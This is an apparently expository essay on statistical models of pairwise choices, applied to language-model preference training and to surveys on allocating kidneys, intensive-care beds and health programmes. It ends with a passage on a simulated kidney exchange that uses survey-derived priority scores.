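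Mixture models can fail to recover separate sets of values even on simulated data. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) fits mixtures of Bradley–Terry models and tests the method on data generated from known mixtures. The method recovered the right parameters in most settings, but it failed when many groups had similar scores and when most answers were noise. The first problem could easily arise in a survey about patients, because people with different moral views often agree on most cases.

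Theoretical results are also mixed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that choices between two responses can't identify an unrestricted distribution of annotator types, but that assuming a small number of types can help. According to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a mixture of exactly two Bradley–Terry models is identified in almost all cases if there are at least five options and the data cover every pair. The data don't show that there are only two types, so the analyst has to justify that assumption some other way.

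Suppose 70% of users prefer chatbot X to chatbot Y by 1 unit of utility and the other 30% prefer Y by 3. At β = 1, users choose X in 53% of single comparisons, but Y's average utility is higher by 0.2. If each user repeats the comparison several times, an analyst can estimate each user's utility gap before averaging. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeats this takes, with rankings of language models as its main example. The average is meaningful only if a utility gap of 1 matters equally to every user, which the choices can't establish.

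Ignoring who gave each answer can mean losing useful data, even when the goal is a single model for everyone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies language models trained directly on choices by several types of user, each following the Bradley–Terry formula. It proves that with more than three types, any training objective that reliably finds the best single policy must discard every example on which the users disagree. In an allocation survey, the questions on which users disagree would usually be the most interesting ones.

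### Noise that varies by prompt

Some prompts are harder to judge than others. A request for the capital of France leaves little room for disagreement, while a vague request for advice leaves a lot. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore let the size of the noise, $q(y)$, depend on the prompt $y$. An annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability

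$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{q(y)}\right).$$

Choices alone can't separate a small difference in reward from a large amount of noise. Khorasani and colleagues try to solve this with data in which annotators also rate how strongly they prefer one response. They convert the rating into a margin $m$ and replace the difference in reward with

$$s = \frac{r_1-r_2-m}{q(y)}.$$

They prove that these scores determine $q(y)$ only if the margins cannot be written as differences between fixed numbers, one for each response. Suppose an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. If the margins are 1, 1 and 2, they are the differences between the numbers 2, 1 and 0, so the scores don't determine the noise. If all three margins are 1, no such numbers exist. Adding the scores for A over B and B over C and subtracting the score for A over C then cancels the rewards and leaves $-1/q(y)$, which gives the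 size of the noise.

Real data fall well short of these conditions. Most prompts in Khorasani and colleagues' training data have only one pair of responses, and annotators do not report the scores used in the theorem. They instead train a small network to predict the noise from features of the prompt. They limit its output to between half and twice the typical value, and freeze the network before training the final language model.

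They tested their best version on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with ratings of strength. This version uses the margins and the learned noise, and corrects for response length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it beat DPO on 65.3% of 800 prompts, according to an automated judge. The same method with constant noise beat DPO on 56.6%. When the two versions were compared directly, the one with learned noise won 57.7% of the time, so learning the noise seemed to help beyond the margins and the length correction.

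A better chatbot doesn't prove that the network measured uncertainty in people's answers. Khorasani and colleagues show that prompts whose responses vary more in length can appear noisier even when all else is equal. Their length correction removes this effect, but they caution that the fitted value may still include other model errors.

Khorasani and colleagues also tested the lognormal version of *MixDPO*, which did no better than DPO. It won between 48% and 50% of comparisons across two model sizes and two sets of prompts. They ran each method with one random seed and did not tune the competing methods exhaustively, so this result doesn't refute the earlier ones on PRISM, but it suggests that the gains from a random β don't automatically carry over to other data.

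*ResponseRank* (2025) presents a related method that does not estimate the noise. It uses rankings of comparisons by how strong each preference appears to be, and trains a model to give larger differences in utility to pairs whose preferences seem stronger. This helps the model learn the size of the differences from less data.

### Lowering β for biased answers

People sometimes make the same mistake, and then collecting more answers doesn't help. For example, when people read about Linda, who was deeply concerned about discrimination as a student, most of them think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be right, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

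Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, ask a language model to estimate the probability $D$ that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β for that answer to

$$\beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

θ is the value of $D$ at which β falls to one half, and $k$ controls how sharply it falls. The estimate concerns the response the annotator chose, so an annotator who avoids the mistake on a misleading question keeps a high β.

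A small example shows why β has to differ between answers. Suppose three annotators choose the biased response and one chooses the correct one. If all four answers have the same β, the reward model scores the biased response higher, whatever that β is. If β is 0.2 for each biased answer and 0.9 for the correct one, the biased answers have a total weight of 0.6, less than the correct answer's 0.9, so the reward model scores the correct response higher.

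Horter and colleagues used a dataset of almost 30,000 test cases covering 29 types of cognitive bias. They simulated annotators by marking the biased response as preferred three times as often as the correct one. Their language model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before training, about 1.8% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with an adjusted β. When the biased and correct answers were equally common, the model gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time with a fixed β and 82.7% with an adjusted one.

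The result depends heavily on the language model that judges the bias. Performance improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the language model detected with more than 85% accuracy, but by at most 1 point for the four types on which its accuracy was below 55%. The annotators' mistaken labels were also simulated, and the dataset specified which response was unbiased.

Questions about patients have no such answer key. A respondent who favours a patient with dependents may be reacting to a sympathetic detail or may sincerely believe that dependents should count. A judge that considers the first explanation more likely would lower β for everyone who sincerely holds that belief, and so treat moral disagreement as noise. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism and limit their method to mistakes that psychologists have long studied.

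### A language model's own temperature

To choose the next word or symbol, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possibility, divides the scores by a temperature τ that the user sets, and applies the softmax function. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this is exactly a random-utility model with Gumbel noise of size τ if the logits are treated as utilities. They asked 12 models to choose between investments with different returns and risks. All 12 were averse to risk and nearly always ranked the investments consistently. But when options A and B were the same investment, nine models gave more than 95% of the probability to one label. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed the odds between the original two. The temperature therefore gives the exact amount of randomness in a model's choice, but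 the logits also reflect preferences for labels and positions, which an analyst could easily mistake for preferences about the options themselves.

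## Surveys on who should receive scarce treatment

Health economists fit logit models to surveys in which people decide who should get a kidney, an operation or the last intensive-care bed. The estimated weights show how much each criterion influenced the answers. They also depend on how researchers design the survey, starting with which criteria they include.

### Choosing the criteria and the pairs

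In *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012) surveyed people in the UK with a direct interest in kidney allocation. They received answers from 908 kidney patients, 41 carers, 48 living donors or relatives of dead donors, and 113 healthcare professionals.

Clark and colleagues drew up a list of criteria, mainly in discussion with clinicians, and tried it on 60 people. Some objected to employment status because it would count against patients who had retired or were too ill to work. When the whole pilot group was asked about it, most wanted it removed. The group gave high rankings to whether patients follow medical advice and whether they caused their own illness. Clark and colleagues left both out because clinicians said that alcohol or drug misuse rarely leads to a kidney transplant and that hospitals would not operate on patients they expected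 to ignore advice. They also dropped life expectancy because it produced absurd pairs of patients, including a 70-year-old with severe arthritis and 12 years to live paired with an otherwise healthy 45-year-old with less time left.

The final survey had six criteria with three levels each:

- waiting time (1 month, 2 years or 10 years)
- tissue match, described by the share of such kidneys that still work after a year (86%, 89% or 90%)
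- number of dependents (0, 1 or 4)
- age (20, 45 or 65)
- other diseases that mainly shorten life (none, moderate or severe)
- other diseases that mainly reduce its quality (none, moderate or severe)

The levels of the criteria combine to give 729 possible patients and more than 265,000 pairs. Clark and colleagues used 18 pairs and showed each respondent nine of them. They took the pairs from an orthogonal design, in which the levels of one criterion are uncorrelated with the levels of the others. With so few pairs, they could estimate only a plain weighted sum and couldn't test, for example, whether dependents count for more when the patient is young.

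Other researchers give up strict orthogonality to get more precise estimates. *Community Preferences for the Allocation & Donation of Organs* (Howard, Jan and colleagues, 2011) is the plan for an Australian survey on organ allocation. The researchers planned to take the criteria from focus groups, estimate rough weights from a pilot with 100 people, and then choose the pairs that should give the smallest standard errors if those weights were right.

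A criterion that is missing from the survey gets no weight, however much people care about it, and respondents can't object to one that is included. *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* asked 172 people more directly which characteristics should affect a patient's priority for a liver, with "not relevant" as a possible answer. Most considered past crime and future contribution to society irrelevant. In a choice experiment, a respondent with that opinion can express it only by never letting the characteristic affect their answers.

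### Why the kidney survey had no "cannot decide" option

Clark and colleagues made respondents choose one patient in every pair, arguing that doctors also have to give each kidney to somebody. They also expected that some respondents who had a preference would use a "cannot decide" option to avoid stating it, because many people in the pilot interviews felt uncomfortable about deciding.

Every skipped question loses information about trade-offs, which is a reasonable concern if the aim is to estimate them. But forcing a choice also hides real indecision, and Saravanan and colleagues proved that single forced answers can't separate indecision from noise or disagreement. Researchers can measure how much this matters by giving only some respondents the option not to choose. An Australian study plan, *Rationale, conceptual issues, and resultant protocol*, includes such a test, in which some people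 may answer that two groups of patients are equivalent while others must choose.

### Measuring criteria in years of waiting

Clark and colleagues analysed the answers with a random-effects probit model. In its usual form, the probability that person $n$ chooses patient A is

$$P_n(A) = \Phi\big(a_n + w\cdot(x_A - x_B)\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which replaces the logistic curve, and $a_n$ is a constant that varies from person to person. The constant allows one respondent to lean towards the patient shown as A and another towards the patient shown as B. The weights $w$ have no subscript $n$, so everyone in a group shares them. Mixed logit would let the weights themselves vary. If half the patients wanted dependents to count and half did not, the probit model would report a single middling weight and treat the difference as noise.

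The model predicted 63% of the answers correctly, while guessing would get about 50%. Some of the remaining 37% must come from people who answered inconsistently and some from people with different values, but this model can't be used to determine how much comes from each.

Clark and colleagues made the weights easier to interpret by dividing each one by the weight on a year of waiting. For patients, an additional dependent had a weight of 0.0635 and a year of waiting had a weight of 0.0443, so a dependent counted as much as 1.43 years on the list. This ratio is safer than a raw weight for comparing groups whose answers may differ in noise, because sensitivity cancels out. The table gives the results in years of waiting.

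| Advantage of one candidate over another | Patients | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| One more dependent | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Kidney 1 point more likely to last a year | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Ten years younger | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| No life-shortening disease instead of a moderate one | 0.0 | 4.5 |
| Moderate life-shortening disease instead of a severe one | 15.3 | 19.4 |
| No disease affecting quality of life instead of a moderate one | −2.7 | −1.8 |
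| Moderate disease affecting quality of life instead of a severe one | 4.2 | 9.0 |

The figure of 15.3 years should not be taken literally, because no wait in the survey was longer than ten years. It means that even the longest wait did not count for as much as a severe disease. Calculating the figure requires assuming that every year of waiting counts equally, including years beyond the range of the data.

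The negative numbers mean that respondents favoured a candidate with mild asthma over one without it. Clark and colleagues suggest that patients did so because many have moderate illnesses themselves.

Professionals gave more weight than patients to youth, to the absence of a moderate life-shortening disease, and to avoiding severe diseases that affect quality of life. The two groups' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for any of the three. Clark and colleagues also report separate significance tests of the ratios, which contradict the intervals. In these tests, the groups differ on tissue matching, even though the ratios are 1.27 and 1.41 and the interval for professionals runs from 0.24 to 2.31. The tests also show no difference on severe diseases affecting quality of life, where the professionals' ratio is more than double the patients'. The intervals are more believable because they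 agree with the model's estimates of how the groups' weights differ.

Ratios become unstable when the weight in the denominator is small. Carers gave a severe life-shortening disease less weight than patients did (0.48 compared with 0.68), but their ratio was higher, at 16.8 years, because they also gave less weight to waiting. With only 41 carers, the interval runs from 2.7 to 30.9 years, so the survey provides almost no evidence on whether carers and patients disagree on this.

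The patients disagreed more clearly among themselves. The 96 from ethnic minorities valued a one-point improvement in kidney survival from a better tissue match at 0.2 years of waiting, compared with 1.5 years for the others. Clark and colleagues point out that fewer people from ethnic minorities donate organs, so a rule that rewards close matches disadvantages minority patients. The UK had already reduced the role of matching in 2006, partly for this reason. Only 7.7% of the patients who stated their ethnicity were non-white, compared with 20.3% of kidney patients nationally, so the average for all patients probably overstates how much a representative group would value a close match.

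*Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients* (Reckers-droog, van Alphen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger and more recent survey, in which 1,046 members of the Dutch public each made 14 choices about which patients to prioritise for surgery. Respondents favoured patients who had waited longer, who would gain more from the operation, and who had a lower quality of life beforehand. In the kidney survey, by contrast, severe illness counted against a candidate. These results conflict less than they seem to, because ill health meant different things in the two surveys. A transplant would not cure the kidney candidate's arthritis, whereas surgery might improve the Dutch patients' poor quality of life.

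### The last intensive-care bed

*Who Gets the Last Bed?* (Street, Street and Flynn, 2021) reports a July 2020 survey of 306 Australians, who were asked to imagine serving as lay members of a hospital ethics committee during a surge of COVID-19. Each respondent judged 14 pairs of patients who needed the last intensive-care bed. The patient who did not get it would probably die. The descriptions gave each patient's age, occupation, caring responsibilities, health before the infection, and chance of survival with the bed, which was 5%, 25% or 50%. Most of these criteria came from guidelines of the Australian and New Zealand Intensive Care Society.

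Street and colleagues fitted a plain logit model and a mixed logit model with normally distributed weights. Each weight in the table is relative to a 25-year-old patient who has no dependents, was in excellent health, and has a 50% chance of survival. The last column follows from the mean and standard deviation.

| Characteristic | Plain logit | Mixed logit, mean | Mixed logit, standard deviation | Implied share with the opposite sign |
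|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of survival | −1.18 | −2.26 | 2.59 | 19% |
| 25% chance of survival | −0.52 | −0.90 | 0.99 | 18% |
| Age 85 | −0.89 | −1.70 | 1.06 | 5% |
| Parent of a child aged 5–12 | 0.96 | 1.51 | 1.24 | 11% |
| Carer for an adult | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 10% |
| Poor health before infection | −0.06 | −0.32 | 1.13 | 39% |

The weight for a 5% chance of survival is almost twice as large in mixed logit, although both models describe the same answers. Mixed logit moves differences between people out of the noise and into the weights. This leaves less noise, but software fixes the size of the noise, so the weights grow instead. The weight for age 85 grows by the same factor, so in both models a 5% chance of survival counts 1.33 times as much against a patient as being 85.

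Switching from plain to mixed logit barely changes the predictions for the whole group either. If one patient has a 50% chance of survival, another has a 5% chance, and they are otherwise alike, plain logit predicts that 76% of answers will favour the first patient. Mixed logit predicts 77% after averaging over the whole distribution of weights, although it predicts that a person who places the average weight on survival would favour the first patient 91% of the time.

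Some ratios between the weights of criteria differ between plain and mixed logit. In plain logit, a 5% chance of survival counts 1.23 times as much as being the parent of a child aged 5 to 12, and in mixed logit it counts 1.50 times as much. Mixed logit separates variation in the weights from the noise, and because some weights vary more than others, this does not increase all the average weights equally.

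Mixed logit also shows disagreement that plain logit misses. Poor health before the infection has a weight close to zero in plain logit, but its standard deviation of 1.13 in mixed logit suggests that many respondents cared about it, with some counting it against the patient and others in the patient's favour.

### Do 19% prefer the patient less likely to survive?

A normal distribution with a mean of −2.264 and a standard deviation of 2.585 lies above zero for a share of

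$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-2.264}{2.585}\right) = \Phi(-0.876) \approx 0.19.$$

Taken literally, the survey answers mean that about one person in five would rather give the bed to a patient with a 5% chance of survival than to an otherwise identical patient with a 50% chance. Sampling error alone gives a plausible range of roughly 13% to 26%.

A survey of German health experts gives a reason to doubt the literal reading. In *Priority setting in the German healthcare system*, Meusel, Mentzakis and colleagues (2023) asked 263 decision-makers, including policymakers, healthcare professionals and researchers, to choose between two health programmes in each of 16 pairs. Meusel and colleagues fitted a mixed logit with independent normal weights. The shares in the last column follow from that model.

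| Feature of the programme | Mean | Standard deviation | Implied share with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats a severe disease | 1.17 | 1.19 | 16% |
| Helps more than 100,000 people | 0.98 | 0.78 | 11% |
| Gives each person more than 5 healthy years | 0.95 | 0.79 | 11% |
| Is cost-effective | 0.90 | 0.89 | 16% |
| Is for over-60s instead of children | −0.83 | 0.57 | 7% |

Some of these minorities may be real. An expert could sensibly prefer a programme for a less severe disease, for example because its patients have longer to live. But it is hard to believe that 16% of German health experts would prefer the less cost-effective of two otherwise identical programmes. More likely, some experts ignored cost-effectiveness while others cared about it a great deal, and the normal distribution extended past zero to cover this range.

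The same thing can happen in the intensive-care survey. Suppose 32% of respondents ignore the chance of survival and the other 68% all give the 5% level a weight of −3.33. The mean is then −2.26, as in the table, and the standard deviation is 1.55. A normal distribution with this mean and standard deviation puts 7% of people above zero, although nobody in the population favours the patient less likely to survive. The actual estimated spread is larger, so people who ignored survival may account for part of the 19%, but not all of it. Street and colleagues also suspect that some respondents did not understand that a higher score meant a better chance of survival.

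### Three groups of respondents

Street and colleagues also fitted latent class models, and chose between all their models with the Bayesian information criterion,

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln N - 2\ln L,$$

where $L$ is the probability that the model gives to the observed answers, $k$ is the number of parameters and $N$ the number of observations. Lower is better, and the first term penalises complicated models. The model with three classes scored 5,096. Mixed logit scored 5,344 with independent weights and 5,603 with correlated ones, which require 210 more parameters.

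The largest class, with 41% of respondents, valued both survival and youth, and counted age against patients from 45. Another class, with 27%, cared most about survival and counted age against patients only from about 65. Both classes gave some extra priority to people with dependents. The remaining 32% of respondents had few weights that differed reliably from zero and seemed to choose almost at random.

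One pair of patients shows how the two more consistent classes differ. Respondents chose between a 25-year-old health worker with a 25% chance of survival and an unemployed 65-year-old with a child under five and a 50% chance of survival. Of those who saw this pair, 9 of the 11 in the survival-focused class chose the 65-year-old, while 13 of the 17 in the class that also valued youth chose the 25-year-old. The classes differed little in age, education, health or other personal characteristics, so a committee could not represent them by balancing its membership on those characteristics.

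The better BIC is good evidence against a single bell-shaped distribution, but weaker evidence for exactly three kinds of people. In *What Value Do Dutch Citizens Place on Health Interventions*, a choice experiment about how to share health gains between income groups, the BIC kept improving as the number of classes rose from one to nine. The researchers chose four because those classes were distinct and easy to interpret. *Flexibility without foresight* (2025) warns that a better fit from mixed logit or latent classes may not lead to better predictions, and finds that researchers have rarely checked whether it does.

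### The class that seems to choose at random

The third of the public who chose at random may not have been paying attention, may have been unable to decide, or may have objected to choosing between patients at all. Street and colleagues asked further questions that help to separate these explanations. After every pair, respondents said whether a coin toss or some other random method would have been a fairer way to decide. At the end, 257 of them also picked the best of several ways to decide who gets a bed.

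| | Survival first | Survival and youth | Apparently random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents assigned to the class | 84 | 127 | 95 |
| Random allocation fairer, equal chances of survival | 22.2% | 28.3% | 55.1% |
| Random allocation fairer, different chances of survival | 20.9% | 28.8% | 58.5% |
| Best method: senior doctor or official criteria | 76% | 65% | 53% |
| Best method: first come, first served | 8% | 9% | 18% |
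| Best method: random selection | 0% | 3% | 4% |
| Not sure which method is best | 8% | 18% | 18% |

Members of the apparently random class do not seem to be principled supporters of lotteries. They called random allocation fairer 57% of the time, which is close to the half expected from someone clicking at random on a yes-or-no question. Of the 78 who answered the final question, only 3 chose random selection as the best method. Another 14 chose first come, first served, which also ignores a patient's characteristics, so 22% in total preferred a method of this kind.

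Inattention is also consistent with some choices that the apparently random class made between patients. In one pair, a 55-year-old had a child under five and a 50% chance of survival, while a 75-year-old had a teenage child and a 25% chance. Of the 28 people in the other two classes who saw this pair, 27 chose the 55-year-old, but 10 of the 15 in the apparently random class chose the 75-year-old. Careful indecision between two equally deserving patients would not easily explain this, though a misunderstanding of the survival score could.

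However, the class took about as long over the survey as the others, whereas people who click without reading should finish sooner. Its members also did not all answer the final question at random. 78 random clicks would have given each of the seven possible answers about 11 votes, but three answers got only three votes each. If random clickers spread evenly across the answers, this suggests about 21 of the 78 were clicking at random by then, although with such small counts the true number could be nearer half.

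The evidence for indecision is weaker. Undecided people should find the task harder, but reported difficulty in choosing or in telling the patients apart did not differ significantly between the classes. Street and colleagues had also expected more support for random allocation when both patients had the same chance of survival, but found no such effect in any class.

Some of the class may have objected to making the choice themselves. A respondent can believe that a coin toss is fairer than an untrained stranger's judgement and still want a senior doctor or official rules to decide. This could explain why 57% supported randomness after each pair but 53% later preferred a doctor or criteria. This is a guess, because Street and colleagues did not ask about it.

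Other surveys make it unlikely that a third of Australians want a lottery as such. In *Lottery or Triage?*, Thomas, Roope and colleagues (2025) asked 15,380 people in 14 countries to consider a clinic with 500 vaccine doses for 1,000 nurses. A randomly chosen half read that a lottery would decide who got a dose, and the rest read that independent doctors would select the nurses who would benefit most. On a scale from 0 to 100, average agreement was 37 for the lottery and 61 for the doctors, and in Australia it was 44 and 64. The description may have favoured the doctors by suggesting that they knew exactly who would benefit. Thomas and colleagues also cite a study of ventilators by Awad and colleagues in which large groups wanted either extensive triage or none at all, so some people do oppose choosing between patients on principle.

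Most plausibly, many of the answers in this class come from inattention or misunderstanding, and others from an objection to choosing. The interpretation matters because many analysts would delete the class. *The Garbage Class Mixed Logit Model* adds a class for low-quality answers to ordinary mixed logit, and reports that this has the same effect as screening out careless respondents by hand. *Prognostic Information on Progression to Dementia*, a study of how people value states of health, fixed every weight in one class at zero and removed anyone with more than a 50% chance of belonging to it. A similar rule in the intensive-care survey could remove up to 95 of the 306 respondents. The averages would then be more precise, but they would exclude any respondents who thought that nobody should choose between patients.

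### Turning weights into priorities

Meusel and colleagues used their weights to rank 24 kinds of health intervention. They described each by the same six criteria and computed how likely the German decision-makers were to choose it. A programme to prevent suicide by strengthening family and community ties ranked first. Many interventions got similar scores because five of the six criteria had only two levels.

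They also concluded that decision-makers prefer efficiency to equity, but that conclusion depends on how they grouped the criteria. They counted the number of people helped, the benefit to each person and cost-effectiveness as efficiency criteria, whose weights add up to 2.84. They counted severity, age and public subsidy as equity criteria. Severity had the largest weight, at 1.17, but subsidy hardly mattered and older age counted against a programme. Replacing subsidy with another equity criterion that the experts valued would have narrowed the gap between efficiency and equity without any change in their opinions.

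In *Developing the Iranian health insurance benefit optimization model* (2025), Darvishi, Akbari Sari and colleagues built survey weights into a tool for deciding what health insurance should cover. They showed 163 experts 13 sets of four criteria and asked for the most and least important in each. They then fitted a mixed logit model to the answers and converted the results into percentage weights. Cost-effectiveness received 30.5% of the total weight and ease of use received 1%.

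These percentages are proportional to the model's odds ratios, which are exponentials of the estimated utilities, so they depend on the noise in the answers. Cost-effectiveness had an odds ratio of 5.58 relative to safety, so it counts 5.58 times as much as safety in the tool. If the experts had held the same opinions but answered more carefully, with twice the sensitivity, the odds ratio would have been 5.58 squared, and cost-effectiveness would have counted about 31 times as much as safety. The ratios to waiting time in the kidney survey do not have this problem.

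### Who answers, and what they are choosing

Online panels can include people who are not who they say they are. In *Did a bot eat your homework?*, Gonzalez, Grover and colleagues (2023) paid members of an online panel about $8 each to complete a choice experiment for US patients with multiple myeloma, a cancer mostly diagnosed after age 65. The 350 respondents had an average age of 43. Twenty-seven of them always chose the option in the same position. The rest did poorly on some comprehension questions, and only 20% answered the hardest one correctly. In a latent class model, a sizeable group's answers varied so much that they looked like those of bots or people pretending to be patients. Street and colleagues removed four respondents, two of them because random strings of letters suggested a bot. Any more sophisticated bots that remained would probably have ended up in the apparently random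 class.

In surveys of real experts and patients, most of the people invited never answer. Only 12% of the 2,153 German decision-makers whom Meusel and colleagues contacted returned a complete questionnaire. Clark and colleagues recruited mainly through a leaflet in a kidney charity's newsletter with a circulation of about 20,000, so their respondents were people interested enough to request a questionnaire. Matching a sample to the population by age and sex, as Street and colleagues did, doesn't remove this self-selection.

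The choices are also simpler than real ones. A doctor doesn't know that one patient has exactly a 25% chance of survival and another exactly 50%, and Street and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it harder to act on an uncertain estimate. Survey respondents also don't have to explain their decision to a family or hear other committee members' arguments before voting, and the surveys can't show how much doing either would change their answers. Interviews can reveal some of the reasoning behind a choice, and Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog (2026), in *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients*, asked Dutch citizens to think aloud for this purpose.

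Clark and colleagues considered whether hospitals could use the study's weights directly to allocate kidneys, much as US hospitals use a numerical score to allocate livers. They thought this would make decisions more transparent but advised against it, because a formula based on one survey would displace other valid evidence about who should be treated first.

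## A simulated kidney exchange run on survey answers

Clark and colleagues advised hospitals against allocating kidneys directly by survey weights. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) simulated a similar approach, with one fixed score for each type of patient. A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020), reused the same survey answers but drew the priorities at random from a mixed logit model. This turns variation in survey answers into variation in who gets a kidney, so it matters whether the answers vary because people disagree or because they make errors.

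### How kidney exchange works

Some patients have a relative or friend who would give them a kidney but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets two such patients swap donors, or three trade donors in a ring. The rings are short because hospitals perform all the operations at once, so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney. Donors with no particular patient in mind can also start longer chains. Chang, Khare and Shmoys (2026), in *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange*, report that more than 90,000 people were on the US waiting list in 2025 and that most wait three to five years for a kidney from a dead donor.

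Suppose pair X has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while pairs Y and Z each have a patient with type B and a donor with type A. X can swap with Y or with Z but not with both, because X's donor can give only one kidney. Researchers call a set of swaps that can all go ahead together a matching. To find the best one, software gives a score $s_{uv}$ to each possible donation from pair $u$'s donor to pair $v$'s patient, and solves

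$$\max \sum_c \Big[\sum_{(u,v)\in c} s_{uv}\Big]\, x_c \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{c\,\ni\, v} x_c \le 1 \ \text{ for every pair } v.$$

Here $x_c$ is 1 if ring $c$ goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't, and the constraint keeps any pair from joining two rings. If every score is 1, the software maximises the number of transplants. That leaves the choice between Y and Z open, so the result depends on the inner workings of the software. Most real exchanges use unequal scores. A committee sets them, and Freedman and colleagues describe the process as often opaque and ad hoc.

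### Two surveys

Freedman and colleagues wanted the public to choose the criteria as well as the weights. They recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person named four characteristics that a kidney policy morally ought to consider and four that it ought not. Eighty said that age ought to count and 10 said that it ought not. The figures were 53 and 5 for health behaviour such as diet and drinking, 44 and 9 for other aspects of health, and 18 and 5 for dependents.

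The researchers kept the first three criteria. Their instructions had mentioned age as an example, which probably increased its lead. People named only what came to mind, so the low figure for dependents doesn't mean the other respondents would have rejected that criterion. Parents and carers did receive extra priority in the intensive-care survey, which listed caring responsibilities.

In the second survey, 289 people chose between pairs of patients. Each patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before their diagnosis, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. These traits combine into eight profiles, which form 28 pairs. Each person judged all 28 pairs, for a total of 8,092 answers. The researchers pooled the answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, with the top score set to 1.

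| Profile | Age | Drinking | Skin cancer | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | rare | no | 94% | 1.000 |
| 3 | 30 | rare | in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 2 | 30 | frequent | no | 63% | 0.103 |
| 5 | 70 | rare | no | 56% | 0.070 |
| 4 | 30 | frequent | in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 7 | 70 | rare | in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 6 | 70 | frequent | no | 24% | 0.011 |
| 8 | 70 | frequent | in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

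According to these scores, a random respondent prefers profile 1 to profile 3 with probability 1.000/(1.000 + 0.236), or 81%. The probability is 70% for profile 3 over profile 2, and 99.7% for profile 1 over profile 8.

Some of the variation looks like error. Compared with any other profile, profile 8 is older, drinks more or has had cancer, and it never has an advantage. People still chose it 6% of the time, and they passed over profile 1 equally often. A few may have thought the sicker patient needed help more, but many of these answers were more likely mistakes.

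The researchers also fitted a version in which each attribute multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The published scores for this version don't fit its formula. Heavy drinking and cancer have factors of 0.291 and 0.132, in some order, so profile 4, which has both, should score 0.038. In the table, profile 4 scores 0.089 and profile 5 scores 0.038. Swapping the scores of profiles 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 7 makes them all fit the formula and ranks the profiles in the same order as the direct scores. The corrected scores imply logit weights of about 2.4 for being 30, 2.0 for drinking rarely and 1.2 for not having had cancer.

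### Breaking ties with the scores

Freedman and colleagues never asked survey respondents to choose between two patients and three, so they did not let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients who can receive a kidney. Among the matchings of that size, it then picks the one with the highest total score, where each donation is scored by the recipient's profile. In the example, two patients can receive a kidney, so X swaps with Y or Z, whichever has the higher-scoring patient.

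The researchers simulated daily matching over five years, 20 times with the scores and 20 times without. They assumed that only half of the planned swaps would go ahead, since real ones often fall through. About 62% of pairs found a match with or without the scores. The rate was roughly the same for every profile when the scores weren't used, but when they were, patients with profile 1 found a match nearly twice as often as patients with profile 8.

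The scores mainly affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually found a swap under either rule. Respondents were therefore mostly choosing between patients in hard-to-match pairs, although the survey had not mentioned blood types.

### How noise changes the scores

The algorithm adds up the scores of everyone in a matching, so it treats a patient with profile 1 as worth more than four patients with profile 3. If two matchings of the same size differ only in that the first includes patients with profiles 1 and 8 while the second includes two patients with profile 3, the algorithm chooses the first, because those patients' scores total 1.003 rather than 0.472. But a Bradley–Terry score, like the percentage weights in the Iranian insurance tool, also depends on how noisy the answers are.

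A Bradley–Terry score is the exponential of a utility, so if all the answers were four times as noisy, each score would be raised to the power 1/4. Profiles 1, 3 and 8 would then score 1.000, 0.697 and 0.229, and the second matching would have the higher total, 1.394 against 1.229. Noise 2.4 times as large would be enough to reverse the result without any change in people's values.

Using the logarithms of the scores avoids this problem. The first matching then totals −5.9 and the second −2.9, so the second ranks higher. Four times as much noise would divide both totals by four and leave the ranking unchanged. This works only because both matchings contain the same number of patients, which makes the zero point of the utility scale irrelevant. Adding logarithms still relies on a moral assumption, and it doesn't remove the extra influence that consistent respondents can have in pooled data.

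Freedman and colleagues also doubted that a profile with four times the score is four times as important. They repeated the simulation with the profiles in the same order but with scores falling from 1 to 0.993 in steps of 0.001. These scores favour the second matching in the example, by 1.998 to 1.993. Over five simulated years, however, the exchange matched each profile at almost the same rate as with the original scores, and other sets of scores in the same order also made little difference. Conflicts like the one in the example must be rare or largely cancel out. In this exchange, noise matters mainly if it changes the order of the profiles, which can happen when some respondents are noisier than others.

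### Drawing new weights for each pair

A fixed order always puts profile 1 ahead of profile 3, although by the fitted scores about 19% of answers went the other way. Freedman wanted the exchange to reflect such answers too, and fitted a mixed logit model to the same data. Each person has three weights, for a patient being 30, drinking rarely and not having had cancer. The weights follow a joint normal distribution $G$ with means μ and covariances Σ. The likelihood of respondent $k$'s answers is

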